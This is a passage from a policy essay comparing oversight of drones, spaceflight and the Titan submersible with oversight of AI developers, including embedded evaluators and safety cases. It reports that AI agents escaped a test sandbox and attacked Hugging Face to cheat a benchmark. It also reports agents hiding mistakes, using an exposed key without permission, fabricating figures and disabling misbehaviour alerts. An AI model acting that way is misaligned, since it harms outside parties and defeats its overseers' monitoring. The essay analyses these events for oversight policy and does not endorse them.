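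In 2023 the FAA estimated that it would need about five years to publish a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. If the learning period expires in January 2028 and the rule takes that long, the first comprehensive occupant safety rules will arrive around 2033. Congress could have let the FAA draft rules during the learning period and decided later whether to bring them into force. That would have protected the industry from premature regulation without a five-year wait afterwards.

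Congress could also keep extending the learning period indefinitely for the same reason. If American companies flew 100 passenger missions without a death, the risk of a fatal flight could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. One legislator could reasonably ask for more flights to get solid evidence, while another could cite the same 3 per cent and ask for rules now to protect passengers. Gathering evidence will not end the learning period unless Congress says in advance how much it needs.

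The arrangement makes good sense for people on the ground, who have not agreed to any risk, because the FAA can refuse a launch that endangers them. It is less clear how well consent protects customers. A government agency that wants seats for its astronauts can send engineers to examine the spacecraft and refuse to buy until they are satisfied. A tourist can also refuse, but must rely mostly on what the company discloses.

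### The Titan submersible

OceanGate's customers had even less information for judging whether its submersible, Titan, was safe. In June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing all five people on board. They included the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who had designed the vessel and was piloting it.

The US Coast Guard published the findings of its two-year investigation in August 2025. Its board called the deaths preventable. According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the board found that the main causes were OceanGate's inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection. The company had also stored the vessel during the off-season in conditions that probably weakened it.

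The clearest example of a developer ignoring a limit was the acrylic window on OceanGate's submersible. It was rated for 650 metres, but OceanGate repeatedly took it to about 3,800 metres, almost six times as deep, The Jerusalem Post reported. Such limits are easy to ignore because a part does not necessarily fail as soon as it passes its rating. The window held on many dives, and the Shuttle's O-rings followed a similar pattern.

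OceanGate, however, was less careful than the Shuttle's engineers. According to PortNews, a shipping news site, it did not even investigate signs of structural trouble from earlier dives. Those signs were the quick feedback that is supposed to make step-by-step development safe.

The board described a toxic workplace culture that suppressed safety concerns raised by employees. Rush ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. So the same man influenced the standard, judged whether Titan met it and decided when to dive.

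Defenders of internal judgement often point out that a developer has the most to lose from a failure. Rush staked his life on Titan's hull. He must have believed it was safe, which suggests that OceanGate's problem was less bad incentives than a confident designer whom nobody could overrule. The Alder example, in which a company gains by taking a risk with other people's money, doesn't describe this kind of failure. An outside examiner would have been useful even though the developer and the passengers had the same interests.

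The passengers had chosen a dangerous expedition, but they could agree only to the dangers they knew about. A company that suppresses its own employees' warnings is unlikely to pass them on to customers.

Jason Neubauer, who chaired the board, called for stronger oversight and clear options for operators whose ideas do not fit the existing rules, but not for a ban on experimental vessels. This combination is sensible because inventors who have no lawful way to get a new design reviewed may proceed without a review. The board's 17 recommendations included closer coordination between federal agencies and changes to international maritime policy.

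### What separates the better outcomes from the worse?

Four conditions might explain why some of these developers did better than others: the developer learned quickly from its mistakes, the people at risk accepted the danger, the customer could refuse the product, or an outsider investigated. The table separates Global Hawk's demonstration from the larger aircraft that followed because the Air Force managed them so differently.

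| Case | Quick feedback? | Harm confined to people who accepted it? | Could the customer refuse? | Outside investigation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk demonstration | Yes, from test flights | Mostly a loss of public money | Yes; Congress delayed full production | Yes, during the programme | Useful in combat, but far over its price |
| Global Hawk B | No, production came before much of the testing | Mostly a loss of public money | In principle, but the Air Force was both manager and customer | Yes, repeatedly | Cost per aircraft up 73 per cent; Block 30 gave 27 per cent coverage against 55 required |
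| Predator B | Yes, from prototypes | Mostly a loss of public money | Yes; senior officials slowed the plan | Yes, during the programme | Cost per aircraft up 11 per cent in two years |
| Private spaceflight | Limited by the small number of flights | Largely; licences protect the public | Yes, but tourists know little | Yes, including RAND's review | A pilot died in 2014; too few flights to measure the risk well |
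| Titan | Yes, but OceanGate ignored it | Yes, as far as the passengers understood it | Yes, but they knew little | Only after the loss | All five people on board died |

Outside investigation does not explain which programmes did well. Global Hawk B was investigated more than any other case and still ran into serious trouble, because the Pentagon could reject the advice. Quick feedback seems to matter more, since both Predator B and the first Global Hawk flew before the Air Force committed to buying large numbers. But quick feedback is not always enough, since OceanGate kept diving in Titan despite timely warnings.

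In the better moments of these programmes, someone outside the development team also had the power to impose a delay and used it. The commander at Edwards stopped the test flights until his own side ran them, and Task Force Arnold delayed Predator B. Neither needed a detailed requirement to do so. Both belonged to the Air Force, so they were less independent than an outside regulator would be, but they did not have to answer for the programme's schedule, which may have mattered more.

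Four hand-picked cases can suggest conditions like these but cannot prove them. Predator was a simpler aircraft than Global Hawk, and Titan faced pressures that no drone does. Four other programmes might show a different pattern, and might include some in which a cautious official delayed a good product for years.

Consent is the condition that applies least well to AI. Alder's customers can choose whether to use its model, much as space tourists can choose whether to fly. But a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model has no such choice, and neither do people under a rocket's flight path. American space law protects those people by requiring operators to have a licence.

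## How good has AI developers' own judgement been so far?

An AI developer, unlike a rocket operator, needs no licence to train or test a model, so people outside the company depend heavily on its judgement. They can assess that judgement partly from the frameworks developers have published and partly from incidents in 2026, when models at several companies broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests.

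### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frontier safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework gets 0 per cent on this criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, and 50 per cent if it has a structured approach with important gaps.

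The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the total.

| Score, per cent | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of the twelve | Best provision found on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 26 | 32 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 16 | 47 |
| Measuring risks | 21 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 5 | 17 | 28 |
| Reducing risks | 41 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 54 |
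| Governance | 49 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 51 |

The totals are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues chose it deliberately, and accept that a young industry will do badly against standards that other industries took decades to develop. The results in the last column are harder to excuse, because a company could score almost three times the median just by copying what its competitors had already written. The largest gains would be in governance, which needs no scientific breakthrough.

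Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which some employees check whether others have followed the company's rules. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described a position like this.

Most companies left decisions about serious steps like pausing development open, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could veto a release. Stelling and colleagues gave such wording lower marks than firm promises, though they acknowledge that it may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain. But it makes a promise almost impossible to break. If Alder's framework says that it "may consider" a delay when its model refuses fewer than 990 requests, it can briefly discuss a delay and launch at 970 without breaking its promise.

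The frameworks were also weak on dangers that nobody had listed in advance and on models acting outside human control. For loss of control, which became the most urgent problem within months, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

These scores rate documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. Other ratings also cover research and technical reports, and their rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, which the researchers disclose. Anthropic's top score was for a version of its policy that still contained its promise to pause.

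### Promises kept and broken

The easiest promise to check is the promise to publish a framework. Sixteen companies made it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

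METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework was among the nine, but the company's record shows that a published condition may have little effect on release decisions. The company had promised to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests were above the draft thresholds.

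xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and they point out that outsiders can't distinguish a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company records and explains its changes. GAO had the same difficulty with the Missile Defense Agency's goals.

### The Hugging Face break-in

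In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test, ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Staff switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because they could learn little about the ability of a model that refused to attack anything. They relied instead on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which they had tested beforehand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report by the company describe what staff saw while the sandbox was failing.

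| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
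| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
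| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests, made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. Hugging Face had already contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

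According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as passwords for other systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

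The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 turned out to be impossible, and together they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

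OpenAI staff had seen serious warning signs three times before the break-in, although the company could not have predicted every step and the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. In June and July, staff looked into the trouble and decided that testing could continue or resume. Space Shuttle engineers did much the same with damaged O-rings. OpenAI wrote in its public post that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

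The failure was partly due to OpenAI's choice of what to monitor. It already had software that monitored models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal programming work, but it did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but by late August staff had spent weeks learning what this attack looked like.

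METR's investigation gives outsiders a partial check on OpenAI's account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they would study and could remove confidential information, but METR reported that every important removal had been mentioned.

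METR did not examine the training incidents in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. A company has little reason to invent mistakes like these, so the account is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete.

### Other companies, other incidents

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* also names Google but gives no details.

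These disclosures make it harder to blame OpenAI's failure on unusual carelessness. They also weaken the case for relying on developers' own judgement, because several of the world's best-informed developers had misjudged whether their tests could affect outsiders. When Anthropic claimed in August that its guardrails prevented such behaviour, it may have meant protections it had added since its own models' break-ins.

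OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* says OpenAI had also acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages.

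On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for reporting such behaviour regularly. In one case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In another, a model looking for a county's earnings figures used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under the new procedure, any employee can ask for a case to be published, but OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish it.

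A month later OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal programming tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in a system for detecting misbehaving models. The company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company listed no outside victims who might have revealed the problem. The incident is more worrying as evidence about its judgement, because a developer cannot rely on its own monitoring if its agents can disable the alerts.

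These cases don't show how often models misbehave, and OpenAI warns against reading its six reports that way. A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so a raw count can make a careful developer seem worse than a competitor that doesn't look.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI reported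 itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes a further allegation that agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If the June date is right, agents were already accessing external systems weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

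Bonta calls that attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His office alleges that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. OpenAI's published timeline supports a narrower claim, that staff resumed testing after agents had taken over an internal service. It doesn't show that anyone expected an attack on another company. Staff had just repaired the flaws they knew about and may have thought that was enough.

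OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI developer had identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the investigation and will continue to do so.

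No court has ruled on any of this. The state is suing under general law, for unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than under a safety standard for AI. It wants up to 2,500 dollars from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to 200,000 dollars, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order would be an external requirement written after the harm had happened.

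### Two tests of one model

OpenAI built its simulation of the break-in from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets, called honeypots, nearby. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The British government's AI Security Institute got a very different result with a pre-release version of Astra. In 29.2 per cent of the institute's simulation runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The Next Web reported these figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, though OpenAI may have seen them earlier.

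Astra looked far safer than the older model in OpenAI's test and almost five times worse in the institute's. Safeguards outside the model don't explain the reversal, because the institute tested with OpenAI's classifiers off and OpenAI let its safeguards observe the models but not stop them. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. Even if OpenAI had made only 100 runs and seen no attacks, the rule of three would put Astra's true attack rate in that test below about 3 per cent.

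However, OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while the institute counted completed ones, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Suppose both models began an attack in 30 of every 100 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol would complete six if it succeeded a fifth of the time, and Astra would complete 29 if it nearly always succeeded. The institute's figures could therefore come from two models that attempt attacks equally often, one of them much better at hacking.

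This can explain why Astra did worse than its predecessor in the British test, but not why that test's result differs from OpenAI's result of zero. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of the institute's runs, so it must have attempted one in at least that many. It evidently did not show the same restraint there as in OpenAI's simulation.

One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra with the Hugging Face attack in mind and then tested it on a situation modelled on the same attack. Such a test can show that a particular fault is gone, but it is less useful for detecting related faults, which an outsider who designs a new situation is more likely to find. The institute may also have tested a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released.

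Customers get Astra with its safeguards on, so neither percentage predicts how often it will attack something while working for them. OpenAI's test supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat what happened in July. The institute's result gives good reason to doubt OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, at least in situations the company had not tested.

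### How much of the restraint was voluntary?

Developers have also held models back when no law required it. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. These decisions were expensive. OpenAI said the work behind its summer training pause caused significant cost and delay to its research.

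Anthropic's decision in April is the clearest evidence of voluntary restraint. OpenAI's decisions are harder to interpret because they came after an accident and under growing outside scrutiny. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the break-in. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and California's did so in September. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a second such accident would have been disastrous for the company as well as dangerous for other people.

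The order of events in July is mixed evidence about OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI began stopping the tests before the public knew of its involvement, so public criticism can't have caused that decision. Its announcement on 21 July was less voluntary. The day before, Hugging Face had told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, and law enforcement already had a report of the attack. OpenAI could have delayed the news but probably couldn't have suppressed it.

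OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki, where no victim was pressing for an explanation, until Reuters reported the episode. About two weeks later, OpenAI published its procedure for regular disclosures. The October report on the disabled alerts is a counterexample, though by then OpenAI had publicly committed to reporting such cases. These episodes suggest that OpenAI's own tests can lead it to delay a model, and that it has been more forthcoming about accidents when outsiders already knew something.

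In September, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models only after a research model gained unauthorised access to the internet four days later.

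### Failures before release

Most of the serious failures of 2026 happened before any public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and so were the Anthropic and Meta models that broke into real systems. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Developers have sometimes misjudged their public releases. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update to hundreds of millions of people, and at least eight states are suing the company over claims that ChatGPT has harmed children and given dangerous medical advice. But developers seem to have guarded against models attacking other systems better in their products than in their laboratories. OpenAI found that running a model in ChatGPT's normal software, with its standard instructions, could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise the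 systems around it in ExploitGym. The company had that protection in July but left it off during the tests.

Staff had a good reason to leave it off, since they wanted to measure what the models could do. This makes the start of a dangerous test a separate decision point, and on 7 July OpenAI's staff went ahead on their own judgement. A law requiring 990 refusals before launch would not have stopped them, because it would not apply to a model that nobody planned to launch.

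## What oversight can work when the requirements cannot be written in advance?

An outside assessor working inside OpenAI could have questioned the decision by staff on 7 July to resume the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the July tests, and questioning the model would not have revealed that.

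Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the July timeline supports the conclusion. Earlier access to models is also not enough. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. But those assessors were still examining models, and the failure in July was mostly one of supervision.

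### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to bring in embedded evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Scope and length | Publication |
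|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further study of monitoring is not yet settled | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
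| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments begin when OpenAI and the assessor agree on a scope, whether or not a launch is near or a warning has been raised. The assessors then see selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. The announced terms don't give any of them the power to stop a test or a release. Transluce's second visit would come closest to a stage gate, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

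Apollo's publication terms protect its findings fairly well. thezvi reports that OpenAI can remove confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

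That rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But some of the most important facts about a safety failure may exist only in conversations. For example, in June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious run did not have to stop. An assessor would want to ask them why, and their reasons might not be written down anywhere.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they can speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably stay silent.

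Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

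The harshest critics are three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knew from experience what investigators needed, though losing his job may have made him judge OpenAI more severely. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

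The agreements fall short of the September pledge, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and speak to colleagues without permission. They still improve on OpenAI's pilot that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. In three weeks, the two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they did not verify its claim to have fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards.

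### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Otherwise, Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

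Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation at the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

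Anthropic chose these terms, and they could have been more restrictive. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

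Even an evaluator with good terms may be unable to publish all the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Readers knew that important evidence was missing, but they could not check whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

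METR keeps most of what it sees confidential, but a reader who trusts METR loses little by this. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, and those examiners also keep most of what they see confidential. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

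In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison for a different reason. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, he said, but "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR and Redwood had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

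More evaluators would help, but they are scarce and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least a billion dollars over five years building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

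External evaluators can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had exceeded the intended limits during cybersecurity tests run by two of its external partners. Evaluators who run dangerous experiments need the same supervision as the developer's staff.

Developers have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, to protect trade secrets. Such a rule would make it harder to compare the companies' safeguards.

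### Safety cases

An embedded evaluator has to search a large company for problems. With a safety case, the developer must first write down why it believes the system is safe for a stated use, which gives an outside reviewer something more definite to examine. The reviewer then looks for a weak step in the argument or for evidence that does not support it.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI shows how such an argument fits together. Apollo will assess four claims:

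- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
- If a model did reason about attempting it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the last, and a list of separate test scores would not reveal that connection. If OpenAI could not detect an attempt, its clean record from internal use would show very little. A reviewer who found a serious weakness in the monitoring could therefore tell OpenAI to discount months of reassuring logs, even without finding a model that had misbehaved.

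A safety case also doesn't need a number fixed in advance, but Alder has to defend its standard as well as its result. Alder could argue that 970 refusals are enough because a second filter catches most of the remaining 30 requests and Alder's staff close suspicious accounts within minutes. The reviewer might accept this, or might find that the filter misses those requests too.

The developer's wish to move to the next stage triggers the review, but the reviewer can stop that stage only if a law or contract gives the reviewer that power. In Britain, an offshore oil operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. No AI developer faces such a rule. OpenAI has proposed structured safety documentation for training runs, but it still decides whether to continue.

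METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest existing equivalent for AI. METR published one in October 2025 and others in March and May 2026. The March review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. METR may have given Anthropic its opinion earlier, but the public learned of it after the release.

People preparing a safety case can also end up looking for reasons to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The project had an independent safety adviser, who did not correct the mistake.

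A reviewer of Alder's case should therefore spend some time looking for dangers the document doesn't mention. That takes longer than checking the document and requires the kind of access an embedded evaluator has, so case review and embedded evaluation work better together.

### Change plans agreed in advance

If a company changes its model each month, a full review of every update would overwhelm both the company and the reviewers. The FDA has a procedure for this problem in medical devices that use AI. At the end of 2022, Congress confirmed the agency's power to use it.

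When a company applies to sell a medical device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the updates the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong, including from the combined effect of several updates. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

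Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a set of test images. If retraining lowers that figure to 93 per cent, the company cannot release that version under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

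The procedure also limits the drift that occurred with the metal-on-metal hip implant. A company that claims a later device is equivalent to an earlier one must compare it with the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version since altered under a plan. Many small changes under a plan therefore don't move the point of comparison.

With this approach, an agency wouldn't have to invent a standard for every AI developer. Alder would propose its own limits, perhaps at least 970 refusals and no new tools, and the agency would accept or reject them. Once they were accepted, Alder could not lower the 970 minimum after a model failed to meet it. Routine updates would go out without delay, and officials could spend their time on the unusual ones.

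The main difficulty is that a general model has thousands of uses, while stroke software has only one. Alder might train its model to write better spreadsheets and find that it had also become better at breaking into computers. A plan limited to the intended change would not cover this, so Alder would have to test for dangerous abilities after every substantial update. Alder would also be the first to decide whether an update was within its plan. A careless or hurried developer could decide wrongly, and the agency would have to inspect its records to find out.

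### Approval before release

An agency that approved Alder's plan would have to approve its original model too. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed a similar international authority, modelled on drug control, in an interview published on 3 November 2026, according to the Lebanese site Libnanews. Before selling a model, a company would have to give the authority evidence comparing its expected benefits with its possible harms.

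Hinton's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic complained that the government had not explained its concern. Under the proposal, the company would have to present its evidence first, and the model would stay off the market if that evidence was poor.

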